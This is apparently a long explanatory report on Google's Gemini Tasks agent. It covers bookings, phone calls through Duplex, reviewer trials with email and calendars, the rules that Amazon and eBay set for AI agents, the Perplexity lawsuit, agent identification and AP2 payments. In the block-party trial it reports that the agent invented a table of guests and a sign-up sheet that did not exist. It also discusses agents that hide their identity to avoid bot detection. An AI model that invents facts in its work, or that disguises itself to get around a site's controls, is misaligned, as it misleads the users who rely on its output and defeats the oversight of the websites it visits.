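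Google has since added several booking services, but apparently not a Resy connector. In August, PPC Land (2026) found ten connectors on Google's list that worked with Spark. The table shows the ones that handle bookings, and two services that did not work with Spark.

| Service | What people book there | Connector for Spark in August | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTable | Restaurant tables | Yes | US and UK |
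| Ticketmaster | Event tickets | Yes | US |
| Viator | Tours and activities | Yes | US |
| Zillow | Apartment viewings | Yes | US |
| Zocdoc | Medical appointments | No, only in Gemini's chat | US |
| Resy | Restaurant tables | No | None |

Later announcements do not mention Resy either. *Gemini just got a big upgrade with new connected apps* (McNeal, 2026) reported the addition of SeatGeek, a ticket seller, in September. On 20 November, *Gemini's latest Connected Apps additions include Target and major grocery chains* (Schenck, 2026) listed shops and financial services. The omission is odd because, according to PPC Land, Google Search has used Resy, OpenTable and other services for its AI booking feature in the US since November 2025.

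A user could try to have the agent book on Resy's ordinary website, but would still have to be available each time. Google says that Spark asks for confirmation before every task that involves browsing and before it submits a form. The agent could therefore start a scheduled booking every second Friday, but it probably could not finish one while the user was asleep. No trial has tested this on Resy.

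Since the end of June, users with technical skills have also been able to add their own connections through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI systems to other services. That helps with Resy only if someone has built a connection for it.

Even a connector may not complete the booking. *Now you can connect even more of your favorite apps and services* (Lowe, 2026), Google's August announcement of a group of connectors, offered OpenTable for reserving dinner but Ticketmaster only for searching for tickets. Connectors can also arrive late. Google promised the group "over the next few weeks", including Angi and Thumbtack, which help people find plumbers and other tradespeople. More than three months later, Schenck reported that those two were still weeks away.

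On the August list, OpenTable was the only booking connector for Spark that worked outside the US, and the only other country it covered was the UK, where Spark was unavailable. Unless Google has since expanded the list, users outside the US will need the browser for most bookings.

Google's *Find rental properties & book tours on Zillow with Gemini Apps* gives the clearest description of a booking through a connector. The user describes the apartment, picks from the results, chooses among the available viewing times and confirms the contact details, and Gemini then books the viewings. Because the user makes every important choice, a wrong booking is less likely, but the agent also saves the user less work. TechRadar does not name the service behind its restaurant booking, so even that trial may not have used a connector.

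### How a phone call works

Many garages, hairdressers and small restaurants have no booking page, or have one that can't handle an unusual request. Gemini can phone the business in those cases, according to *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* (Faisal, 2026).

The calls use Duplex, a Google system that has held spoken conversations with businesses since 2018. Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* announced on 20 November that Duplex was now part of Tasks. Google's earlier voice assistant also phoned as a fallback, checking online booking partners for a table first and calling the restaurant if that failed (Fortune, 2019).

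GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) describes how Gemini phones a restaurant to book, for example, a table for four at seven. Before dialling, Gemini shows the user the number it will call and the information it will share. The user can correct these and add instructions, such as that half past seven would also do. When the restaurant answers, Gemini tells the restaurant that it is Google's AI assistant and that the call is recorded. The restaurant needs no special equipment.

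If the restaurant has no table at 7:00 but offers 7:30, Gemini can accept because the user has already allowed it. If the restaurant offers 9:00 or asks for something else outside the plan, Gemini ends the call and reports back. The user then gets a summary and a transcript. The transcript is worth reading because a short summary could make a place on a waiting list look much like a reservation.

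In the only example with a known result, Gemini phoned two car dealerships at once for Woodward and got an appointment in under five minutes. The minivan's check engine light had come on, and Woodward wanted an early Friday slot nearby. According to Newsroom America, Gemini found the dealerships on Google Maps, and Steele adds that it chose a time when Woodward's calendar was free.

This errand counts as finished, and it shows how calling could save a person from phoning dealerships one by one and waiting on hold. But it is a single success that Google chose to publish. There is no known independent trial of calling in Tasks. The May and August trials predate the feature, and Singh's November trials used phone apps. GeekRadar notes that Google's account of the technology gives no booking success rate for noisy restaurants.

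Noise and pauses make phone calls difficult for Gemini, which has to decide whether to speak or wait. A silence may mean the host is checking the diary, and a second voice may belong to a customer at the counter. Google says it uses separate audio and timing models for this, but that doesn't show how often they work.

Experience with older versions of Duplex is a poor guide to the current one. Google trained each of the first Duplex models on one kind of call, so a model for restaurant bookings needed many new examples before it could handle calls to another kind of business. By 2022, Google was using LaMDA, an earlier language model, on live calls. The current system works from a written description of the job and, by Faisal's account, runs entirely on Gemini 4 models. It should therefore handle a wider range of requests, including ones Google did not plan for.

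### Who can use calling, and whom it can call

Calling is available only to adults in the US who have a personal Google account and a device set to English. Gemini phones only verified US businesses with US numbers. The five excluded states were also on Fortune's 2019 list of states without Duplex calls, along with Kentucky and Texas. Google said then that it wanted to respect local and state laws.

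Businesses can opt out of the calls. If a garage has done so, the user has to phone it or choose another one. Steele suggests this could become a problem for Tasks, as businesses are increasingly turning AI agents away. There are no figures for how many have opted out of the calls.

Two other Google features also phone businesses, but testing them would not show how well Tasks works. Oberoi (2026), in *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*, describes the first, Call for Me, as an early preview for paying subscribers with a Pixel 11 phone. It gets through automated menus and waits on hold, and the user can read a live transcript and take over the conversation at any point. The second, in Google Search, does research rather than errands. It phones local shops to ask about stock and discounts, then sends the user a summary by text or email.

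### Why a booking is harder than a basket

A television usually stays in stock while the buyer decides, but a table at seven on Friday may be taken within minutes. Spark's pause for approval adds to this risk, because a table it finds at noon may be gone if the user doesn't approve it until three. The risk is greater for a day out, where losing one booking can affect another. If Spark had reserved lunch and then lost the museum slot while Schwartz decided, the lunch might have had to move too. TechRadar reports no such problem, but its account ends at the approval, so the trial did not test whether the tickets were still available afterwards.

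On the phone, the agent can avoid the delay by accepting a slot during the call, and Woodward's instructions were specific enough for that. But if it phones two dealerships at once, it could accept appointments at both. Newsroom America reports one appointment and does not describe how the other call ended.

Cancellation terms matter more for bookings than for most shopping baskets, which a shopper can abandon for free. A restaurant may charge a party that cancels late, and a museum may refuse to refund a ticket. None of these trials tested whether the agent finds the terms, interprets them correctly or mentions them before asking for approval. Users can ask the agent to report the cancellation deadline and any fee, but should still check the terms on the booking page.

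Some restaurants want a deposit or a card number to hold a table. GeekRadar reports that Gemini can't give a card number or pay during a call, so the user has to finish these bookings, though they will at least know that a table is free and what it will cost to hold. On a website, the agent may ask the user to type in the card details and could then continue. None of the reported bookings involved a deposit, so it is unclear how smoothly that works.

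The agent also has to handle preferences the user never stated. The best evidence on this is in TechCrunch's May review, although the task was research, not a booking. The reviewer asked Spark for summer activities for a teenager within about 30 minutes' drive. Spark found activities that suited the child's interests and worked out the distances, but it left out dates and prices because the request had not mentioned them, so the reviewer had to look them up. Most parents would want both before choosing an activity, and an agent that booked from such a list could pick one that clashed with a holiday or cost too much.

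Spark did better with another request in the same review. When asked for a packing list for an outdoor event, it also pointed out that the event did not allow dogs. It is hard to tell from two examples how often Spark supplies facts that the user needs but did not request.

The family day out should have been a good test of unstated preferences, since toddlers may need an early lunch, a high chair and room for a stroller. TechRadar does not report whether Spark asked about any of these or allowed for them. Until someone tests this, it is safer to state such preferences in the request, for example "A table for four on Friday, any time from 5:30 to 6:30, indoors, with room for a stroller, and don't book if there is a deposit". The extra details take a few seconds to type and also define which offers the agent may accept during a call.

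## How well does it manage a calendar, an inbox and repeated jobs?

Gemini Tasks has worked best in Google's own services, where it can read the user's email, calendar and files directly. In trials, it put calendar events on the right dates, wrote emails that sounded like the user and found a local event that a reviewer would have missed. But it also left a spouse off a family email and mentioned a sign-up sheet that did not exist. Google has since given the agent access to more services, but that alone does not prevent such mistakes.

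### Google's stage demonstration, repeated at home

When Google announced Spark at I/O in May, Woodward gave it three jobs on stage. Later that month, Jay Peters, a reporter at The Verge, gave it similar jobs at home and found the results impressive but uneven (Peters, 2026, *Gemini's new AI agent is about as good as Google's demo*).

Woodward's first job for Spark was to write an email, in his own style, to a Google team about recent product launches. Peters asked for a draft email to "my wife" giving the household's average monthly grocery spending in 2026. Spark worked out who she was, found the budget spreadsheet even though its file name did not include "budget", calculated the average and left a draft in Gmail. The draft used her first name, which her email address does not contain, and a sign-off that the couple use only with each other.

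The average needed checking because Spark included May before the month was over. If a family spends $800 in each of the first four months and $600 so far in May, that method gives an average of $760 instead of $800. Peters does not say whether the draft mentioned that May was incomplete.

The second job, planning a block party, went badly. Spark invented a table of which friends and relatives were bringing what, made an ugly slide deck about city permits, and drafted an email that referred to a shared sign-up sheet that didn't exist. When Peters asked for the sheet, Spark took a few minutes to create it and add the link to the draft. Spark had few facts to find because Peters wasn't planning a real party, but it could have asked him for them.

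For the third job, Peters combined three requests: a hot pink calendar event each month before his wife's birthday, a draft email to the family about the first episode of the latest season of the TV show *Taskmaster*, and a document about getting a toddler ready for preschool. Spark asked for access to his contacts. Peters refused, and Spark finished about four minutes later.

The events were on the correct day of each month, in Google's "flamingo" pink. The email to Peters's immediate family named the right episode but linked to a trailer, and it left out his wife. Only Peters could open the preschool checklist in Google Drive. When he asked Spark to give his wife access, it replied that it could not.

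The calendar events count as a finished errand. Peters asked Spark only to draft the emails, so leaving them unsent was not a failure, but the trial did not test whether Spark would send the right message to the right people. Both of the family's drafts needed a check before being sent. Peters kept watching Spark work or checking its notifications, which used up some of the time Spark was meant to save.

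Peters's Google account was also about two decades old. Someone with a new account, or with most of their email elsewhere, would give the agent much less information.

### Email and household records

In late August, Singh (2026) described in *Gemini Spark is almost a dream AI assistant* how Spark handled a more ordinary task, a complaint about a defective mattress from Amazon. Given only the product name, Spark found the order in Gmail, found a customer support address and drafted the complaint. Singh read the draft and pressed "Send". Singh estimated that the same job would have taken at least 15 minutes by hand.

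Much of the value was in finding the support address, which was outside Google's services. Singh says companies increasingly hide such addresses to steer customers towards chatbots. Singh does not report a reply from Amazon, so it is unclear whether the address worked or the complaint succeeded.

In the same article, Singh was less happy with how Spark checked its own work. It missed a few defects, and Singh had to look in another Google app and go back and forth with Spark to correct them. Singh thought Perplexity Computer, a competing agent that can pass parts of a job to models from several companies, checked its results much better. At the time, Spark ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash, a newer model than the one Peters had used.

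By 27 November, Singh was reporting that Google's own services "worked absolutely perfectly". Singh had long used the agent to write everyday Gmail replies and drafts, and to change spreadsheets without knowing the formulas. This is the most recent verdict and draws on months of use, so it is more informative than a single trial. But it is a passing remark in an article about phone apps, with no list of jobs or count of mistakes. The agent may have improved since August, or Singh may have been describing easier work.

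In Google's example of work with household records, Gemini traced a $389 electricity bill to a heat pump. Nobody outside Google has reported checking the diagnosis. It is plausible, but a bill normally shows only the whole house's usage, so Gemini either had other information or inferred that the pump was responsible. Newsroom America mentions no records other than past billing statements. A lower bill after a change to the pump's timer would be better evidence.

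There is less evidence about clearing out an inbox, the first use that Google suggests in its August guide. The agent is supposed to summarise or archive newsletters and unsubscribe from mailing lists, but none of these reviewers describes trying that. Tom's Guide's *I'm using Gemini now for my Gmail*, from around May 2025, reported that Gemini worked only about 25% of the time during an inbox clean-up. That article is about the assistant inside Gmail, a different and much older feature, so the figure does not measure how well Gemini Tasks works.

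### Jobs that repeat

In TechCrunch's May review, *I put Google's 24/7 AI assistant Gemini Spark to work*, the reviewer asked Spark for a digest every Friday of the five newsletter articles most worth reading, each with a link. Spark searched the inbox and produced the first digest within moments. The reviewer generally liked the choices, but there were only four, because Spark had interpreted "five" as "4-5". The link led to a Google redirect page that did not redirect, so the reviewer had to click again to reach the article.

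Those are small faults in a digest. The same misreading would matter more in an order for five concert tickets.

A weekly list of things to do at the weekend worked better. The reviewer lives in a smaller city where no single source lists everything, and would otherwise have had to check newsletters, websites and Facebook groups. Spark searched the web, and searched Gmail for local newsletters. It found an event the reviewer had never heard of, the Annual Beaver Queen Pageant, where people in beaver costumes raise money for wetland conservation. The reviewer could add an event to the calendar just by replying and then clicking to confirm.

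Both jobs were meant to run every week, but the review describes only one result from each. The review appeared within days of Spark's release, too early to show whether the digest would still be good in its tenth week. Small error rates add up over repeated runs. If a weekly job goes wrong one time in 20 and each run is independent, it has about a 7% chance of going a year without a mistake.

In the same review, Spark also chose too long an interval between price checks for most sales. In June, Google said that Spark could now react to events as they happened, for example by sending a report when a share price reached a set level. It could also watch news sites, shopping, weather and sport, as well as email. That should suit some jobs better than a fixed timetable, but none of these trials tested how quickly or reliably it reacts.

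Singh's November article has the only account of long-term use. Singh often has the agent watch for expected emails and chase customer support staff who are slow to help. Singh does not say how many emails the agent caught or missed.

A missed email is hard to notice because an agent stays silent both when it overlooks a message and when it has nothing to report. Google suggested in July that busy parents could have Spark sort through school emails so they never miss a permission slip deadline. A parent could check for missed emails by comparing the agent's reports with the inbox for a few weeks before relying on it.

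### Do connectors explain the better results?

Gemini reaches Gmail, Calendar and Drive through connectors. It can create a calendar event by passing on a title, date, time and colour. On a web page, it would have to find the right button, open a form, choose the date and check that the page had saved the event. Singh says the connectors' direct access is why Gemini can do such jobs without using the apps' screens. That access probably removes many chances for error.

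Connectors cannot be the whole explanation, though. Outside apps that have them did not work as well for Singh as Google's own apps did. The Gmail assistant that Tom's Guide tried failed most of the time, even though it had no outside website to deal with.

Google's services have other advantages. Google builds both the agent and the apps, which often hold years of information about the user. Spark could imitate Peters's private sign-off because it had Peters's emails. Outside shops and restaurants also can't block the agent from Google Calendar.

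The jobs are also easier to finish. A private calendar event costs nothing and is simple to delete, and a draft doesn't commit the user to anything until they send it. The museum tickets and television in Schwartz's August trial involved money and another company. Comparing these results therefore mixes the effect of connectors with that of easier jobs. None of these reviewers ran a fairer test, which would give the agent the same 20 events to enter in Google Calendar through the connector and in another calendar through its website, then count the errors.

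### Failures of access and failures of judgement

Some early failures happened because the agent could not reach a service or perform an action, and others because it made a poor choice when it had the access it needed. The table separates the two kinds and lists the changes Google has made since.

| What went wrong in May | Trial | Kind of failure | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not put a packing list in Google Keep | TechCrunch | Access | Google connected Keep in June |
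| Could not share a document with a spouse | Peters | Access | Not among the actions Google listed in August |
| Left the spouse off a family email | Peters | Probably judgement | No repeat trial |
| Linked to a trailer instead of the episode | Peters | Probably judgement | No repeat trial |
| Mentioned a sign-up sheet that did not exist | Peters | Judgement | No repeat trial |
| Listed four articles instead of five | TechCrunch | Judgement | No repeat trial |

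In May, Spark wrote a good packing list but could not save it to Google Keep, the company's note-taking app, and offered a document or a draft email instead. The reviewer called this a "huge oversight". Google responded quickly, announcing a connection to Keep about a month later. According to Google's August guide, Spark can search existing notes and create new ones, but the new notes are private, so a family would still have to share the packing list by hand.

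Sharing documents has improved less. On 16 July, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Gemini Spark can now do more things for you* that Spark could edit Google Docs and work on both private and shared spreadsheets and presentations. That helps when other people already have access to a file. Google's August list of actions includes searching for, renaming and deleting files in Drive, but not giving another person access. A user could probably get round this by sharing an empty document and then asking the agent to fill it in.

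The missing spouse is harder to classify. Peters had refused Spark access to the contacts list, which might have shown who belonged to the family. But Spark found the other relatives, and it had found her address for the grocery email, so it more likely had the information and failed to use it. The trailer is also hard to classify, since Spark may not have found a page with the full episode, in which case it should have told Peters.

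A connector that gives the agent full access to Gmail can't correct a poor choice of recipients. The agent can get every address right and still email the wrong people, and the connector may let it do so faster. Newer models may choose better, and Singh's November verdict is a reason to expect some improvement since Peters's trial. Repeating Peters's family email and checking the recipients would be a fair test.

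Confirmations give the user a chance to catch such mistakes, but Google does not require them for every change. According to its August guide, the user must review planned edits to shared documents, spreadsheets and presentations. In Google Tasks, the separate to-do list, the agent can change many private items at once without asking. If a user asks it to clear out old reminders, it could misjudge which ones are old and delete the wrong ones before the user sees a list. For such jobs, it is safer to ask for the list first and request the deletion in a second message.

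## Will websites let the agent finish?

Some websites will let the agent finish, but Amazon restricts AI agents and eBay forbids them unless it gives permission. No website is known to have refused Gemini Tasks by name. The clearest refusals concern agents from Perplexity and Meta, and Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity has so far done little to settle whether a site must accept AI agents.

On 17 November, the day the agent became free, Rijo asked whether websites would let it finish tasks. The main evidence then was Google's statement that the agent sometimes leaves the final click to the user. That doesn't show that websites are refusing the agent, because Google may have designed it to leave that kind of payment to the user, or the model may have failed to understand the page.

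### What can stop an agent on a page

The first barrier is often the sign-in page. When a sign-in looks unusual, many sites require a one-time code, sent to the user's phone or email, as well as the password. The remote browser may trigger this check more often than the user's own Chrome, because the sign-in comes from one of Google's computers instead of the user's usual laptop. The agent can continue once the user provides the code, but that may take hours if the user is asleep.

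Some pages also show a CAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs, such as picking out the photos that contain a bus. Amazon's rules forbid agents from completing CAPTCHAs.

Bot detection software usually works without asking the visitor anything. It examines how the browser describes itself, where the connection comes from and how the visitor behaves, then admits, tests or blocks the visitor. The name an agent gives is only one clue. HUMAN Security, which sells this kind of software, found that OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, can also be identified by requests it makes in the background. A blocked user may see only an error message or a page that never loads. This makes it hard for a reviewer to tell whether an agent was blocked or misread the page, since it can get stuck at the same point either way.

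A site can also use a file called robots.txt to ask certain automated visitors to stay out, but the file cannot block them. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent*, OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for fetching pages at a user's request obey the file, but Google's equivalent does not. To keep Google's agent out, a site therefore has to block it on its own servers, much as it would block a person.

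### What Amazon and eBay allow

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) restrict agents but do not ban them outright. The conditions define an agent as any software or service that acts for someone with some autonomy, which covers Gemini Tasks. Agents must identify themselves in every request and answer truthfully if asked whether they are human. They must not disguise themselves, for example by imitating human typing speed, or evade any measure meant to control them. Amazon can limit any agent as it sees fit or require it to leave.

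The identification rule was still in the version dated 14 August 2026, according to *Amazon Conditions of Use* on ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Customers also take a risk, because Amazon holds them responsible for everything that happens under their accounts and reserves the right to cancel orders and close accounts. Someone could lose an account with years of purchases and a Prime subscription, as well as the order.

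Amazon seems unusual in setting such detailed conditions. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements* marks the clause as unique among the 352 platforms it compares. Other sites may still prohibit agents through a general ban on robots.

eBay had a general ban of that kind and made it more specific in early 2026. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* compares the two versions of the user agreement. The old one prohibited robots and "other automated means" without eBay's permission. The new one adds "buy-for-me agents", bots driven by large language models, and any automated process that tries to place orders without human review.

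eBay's ban probably covers Gemini even when it pauses for the user to approve the order, because the ban lists bots driven by language models separately from orders placed without human review. The ban also appears to still be in force. eBay revised the agreement again in June, and *eBay User Agreement Update June 2026* (Morton, 2026) reproduces its summary of the changes, which covers live shopping, shipping and arbitration.

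eBay's agreement names no company, as EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision* points out, but its robots.txt file names several, including Perplexity. Google gets one favour. The instructions for eBay's shopping cart pages exclude every automated agent except Google's shopping bot, according to CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*. That bot is probably the program that checks prices for Google's shopping listings, so the exception is unlikely to help someone using Gemini Tasks.

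### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant that can shop for the user. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon asked Perplexity in about late 2024 to keep its agents off the site, and Perplexity agreed, but its agents returned with Comet. Perplexity also declined to label the assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

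Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Both laws concern access to a computer without permission. Perplexity's users had let the assistant into their Amazon accounts without Amazon's permission, so the dispute was about whose permission counts. On 9 March 2026, a district court found that Amazon would probably win on this point, whatever its customers had allowed, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the assistant while the case continued.

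On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy explains in a guest post, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), that the judges treated the assistant as a tool. On the facts before them, the customer "accessed" Amazon by using that tool on their own computer, so Perplexity had probably not broken the hacking laws. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of those laws could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for using an agent. The American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that reading (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*).

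The judges ruled only on access under the hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. In a footnote, they said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling doesn't require Amazon to let any agent in.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then shifted to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. This filing is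 the latest known step in the case.

The ruling probably helps Gemini's local browser more than its remote one. The local browser is the user's own Chrome, which runs on the user's machine, as Comet does. The remote browser connects to the shop from one of Google's computers. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, concluded from the ruling that agent makers should avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit. No court is known to have applied this reasoning to Gemini, and a judge might still decide that the user controls a browser running on Google's computers.

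The ruling may also shift some of the legal risk from the agent's maker to its user. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carried McCarthy's post, asked whether Amazon could now bring claims against its customers. Amazon seems more likely to close a customer's account than to sue, because closing an account is much easier.

### How a website can recognise Gemini

A browser identifies itself with a line of text, called a user-agent string, each time it requests a page. Google's change log shows that it added the name Google-Agent on 20 March 2026. The name is for agents "hosted on Google infrastructure" that browse and act at a user's request, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Google-Agent User Agent* (2026). The remote browser fits that description.

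The local browser doesn't, because it runs on the user's computer. It is unclear how the agent identifies itself there. If it sends the same identifying text as ordinary Chrome, a shop would have to recognise the agent by its behaviour, and the agent would be breaking Amazon's identification rule.

Even the remote browser may not follow that rule exactly. Amazon wants "Agent/" followed by the agent's name. In April, TollBit (2026), a company that helps websites manage AI visitors, published the text that Google's agent sends. It contains "Google-Agent", but not in Amazon's format. It would be easy for Google to change the format or for Amazon to accept the name as it is.

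Any program can call itself Google-Agent, so the name is weak proof that a visitor is Google's agent. Google also publishes the ranges of network addresses its agents use, and a site can check a visitor's address against them. But Google warns in its documentation that both names and addresses can be faked, according to PPC Land's *Google-Agent joins the crawler list as AI browsing gets an official identity*.

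A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. Google is testing one through Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard. According to StudioMeyer, a web agency, Google's agent uses a secret key to create a signature, which it sends with each page request. The website gets the matching public key from an open directory and uses it to check the signature. An impostor fails this check because only someone with Google's secret key can produce a matching signature. If the signature matches, the site can admit the agent automatically or apply whatever rules it has for agents.

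The signature shows that the request came from Google's agent. It doesn't show which customer sent the agent or whether that customer approved the order. A separate system, the Agent Payments Protocol, is meant to do that. The site can also still refuse a signed request. A reliable signature makes Google's agent easier to block as well as easier to admit, which may be one reason a company that expects a refusal would rather not identify its agent.

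On 4 May, Google published *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, which explains how website owners can put its agents on a list of approved visitors. It says that major bot-detection services already support the Web Bot Auth standard. StudioMeyer lists the security companies Cloudflare and Akamai among the supporters, along with a browser that Amazon offers for other companies' agents. This support could save a small shop a good deal of work, because its security provider may check the agents for it.

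But Google signs only some of its agent's requests, so a shop that accepted only signed requests would turn away some genuine Gemini users. Shops can also choose whether to follow the instructions, and there is no published list of those that do. The companies behind Google's connectors, however, have agreed in advance to deal with Gemini, as have shops that adopt the Universal Commerce Protocol, a set of rules for exchanging basket and order data directly.

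### Has any website refused Gemini?

The closest thing to a documented refusal involves an older Google agent. PYMNTS's *Amazon Updates Code to Keep Out Google AI Shopping Tools* reports that Amazon changed its site's code in July 2025 to keep out new AI agents from Google. Digiday identified the target as Project Mariner, an experimental Google agent that browsed the web, and the method as robots.txt. The change shows Amazon's intent in 2025, but it probably has little practical effect on Gemini Tasks, since Google's current agent ignores robots.txt files.

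The table separates rules and actions aimed at Google from those that bear on Gemini only by their wording or by analogy.

| Site and date | Rule or action | Named target | Bearing on Gemini Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, July 2025 | Request in robots.txt to stay out | Google's Project Mariner | Documented refusal of an earlier Google agent |
| Amazon, terms dated August 2026 | Agents must identify themselves and leave if asked | None | Applies by its wording; no known request to Google to leave |
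| Amazon, September 2026 | Block on the site itself | Meta's Muse | Analogy only |
| eBay, early 2026 | Ban on AI agents without permission | None in the user agreement | Probably applies; no known enforcement against Gemini |
| United Airlines, 2026 | Policy restricting AI agents' access | None known | Probably applies; no known enforcement against Gemini |

The published trials don't settle the question either. Schwartz reported no refusal in the August television trial, which included Amazon, but Spark may have filled the basket at another shop. A block could also have gone unreported if Spark moved on to the next shop.

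Amazon's block on Muse shows what a Gemini user could see if a website refused the agent. Constantin reported that on the evening of 20 September, people who had sent Muse to Amazon began to see a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking the site's conditions. Amazon had asked Meta to remove its shop from Muse, and Meta had declined. Amazon blocked Muse even though the two companies are business partners, so a commercial relationship with Amazon would not necessarily protect Google's agent.

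Some of Amazon's complaints about Muse apply less to Gemini. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, though Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords. Google's agent identifies itself when it uses the remote browser, and Google says it doesn't see saved passwords. These differences might make Amazon more willing to negotiate, but Amazon could still block Gemini because its terms let it exclude even an agent that follows every rule.

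### Why sites refuse agents, and why agent makers object

eBay gives safety as its reason. It says its rules keep interactions predictable, protect buyers and sellers, and let it apply usage limits, according to CX Network. Both fraud and server load come into this. A thief testing stolen cards and a customer's agent placing a real order are both programs working through a checkout, and a shop that confuses them either loses money or turns away a customer. An agent comparing prices may also load far more pages than a person would, often without buying anything. Signatures and usage limits could reduce both problems without a complete ban.

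Websites' loss of contact with their customers is harder to fix. Amazon complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products that ignore their shopping history. SiliconANGLE suggested that Amazon also wants to protect the tens of billions of dollars in advertising it could lose if people stop looking at its pages. Amazon didn't give that reason, but the incentive is plain. A person searching for a water filter scrolls past sponsored products, while an agent told to reorder last spring's filter can go straight to the old order.

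Amazon also has its own shopping assistants, and Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports that critics suspect its rules are partly meant to protect them. Scot Wingo, whose company helps brands prepare for AI shopping, told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon wants to remain the "front door" and will probably fight for that position for quite a while. Amazon may have all of these motives at once, and an agent that solved the fraud problem would still threaten its advertising.

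Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as its user, so a customer who may open an account, search for a filter and buy it may also have software do so. Google's decision to ignore robots.txt when its agent acts for a user fits this view. Amazon instead compares agents to food delivery apps, and says that a restaurant should be able to decide whether an app may take orders for it.

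A delivery app is a business that comes between the restaurant and the diner, while Gemini in the user's own Chrome is closer to a browser, and nobody expects shoppers to ask Amazon which browser to use. But users can delegate only the permission they have. Amazon's customers accepted terms that allow agents on certain conditions, so Perplexity's argument does not by itself give the agent a right to ignore those conditions. The hacking case did not settle whether a shop should be able to impose them.

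Sales may influence which sites admit agents more than court rulings do. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* judged that Amazon was right to keep agents out for now because few people used them, but that it would become more vulnerable the longer it resisted. Free access to Gemini Tasks weakens the argument based on low use. If a user asks for the best price on a television at four shops and one blocks the agent, the other three compete for the sale. A small shop that depends on being found has a strong reason to let the agent in, while Amazon can wait longer because it has an advertising business and millions of customers who start their searches there.

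## How does the agent pay, and who bears the loss if it buys wrongly?

Gemini Tasks can pay through Google Pay with a substitute for the user's card number, up to a cap the user sets. These measures help protect the card, but they do little to stop the agent from buying the wrong product. A user who receives the wrong product will usually have to return it to the shop, and will probably bear the loss if the shop refuses the return. American Express has announced cover for AI agents' mistakes, but it is unclear whether the cover has started or includes Gemini.

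### One purchase, from request to receipt

Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a particular rain jacket in medium. The jacket costs $60, and the user sets a $100 spending cap.

Newsroom America describes the cap as a "hard" limit set in advance, but does not explain whether it applies to each order or to everything the agent buys. If the agent ordered the $60 jacket twice, a $100 limit on the total would stop the second order, while a $100 limit on each order would allow both.

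Once the user approves the basket, the agent pays with a token, a substitute number that the card network can match to the real card. The shop does not receive the card number, so a thief who breaks into the shop's records can't steal it.

According to Newsroom America, the user still earns the card's usual points and cashback. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants this to be normal for shopping agents, with each agent using a token for its customer's chosen card.

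If the shop accepts the order, the receipt and tracking details appear in Google Wallet. Rijo reported that Google released Wallet for iPhones in the US on the day it made Tasks free, so American iPhone owners can see them too.

Google says these purchases use the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for showing that a user authorised an agent's purchase. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure sign-in.

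### What each party signs and checks

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the user's authorisation into two digital documents, a Checkout Mandate for what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate for paying for it. Older articles may refer to an Intent Mandate and a Cart Mandate, AP2's names for similar documents in the spring.

If the user is there to approve the final basket, the jacket order goes like this:

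1. The shop sends the agent a signed description of the basket and its price.
2. The agent prepares the two mandates and passes them to an approval screen. This screen has to run on ordinary, predictable code instead of a language model.
3. The user approves the order, and the mandates are signed.
4. The company that supplies the card token checks the Payment Mandate and releases the token. The card network may check the mandate too.
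5. The shop checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the basket it signed, and its payment processor checks that the token is for that basket.
6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, whether they accept or reject the order.

Both mandates contain a code computed from the shop's signed description. If someone changed the order to two jackets after the user approved it, the code would no longer match and the shop should reject the order.

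The signature in the third step can come from the user's digital credential or from an agent provider on a list that the other companies trust. If Google signs as the provider, the proof that the user approved the jacket comes from the company whose agent may have chosen the wrong jacket.

AP2 also allows purchases while the user is away. The user approves limits in advance, such as one medium rain jacket for up to $100. When the agent later finds a jacket, it signs the final mandates with its own key, and the shop checks the basket against the user's limits. The specification recommends that this permission last only as long as the job requires. The agent can't try a second purchase under the same permission unless the first was rejected, which should prevent a duplicate order.

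Google has not said whether Tasks offers this kind of pre-approval. Tasks pauses before "Buy", which fits the version in which the user sees the final basket.

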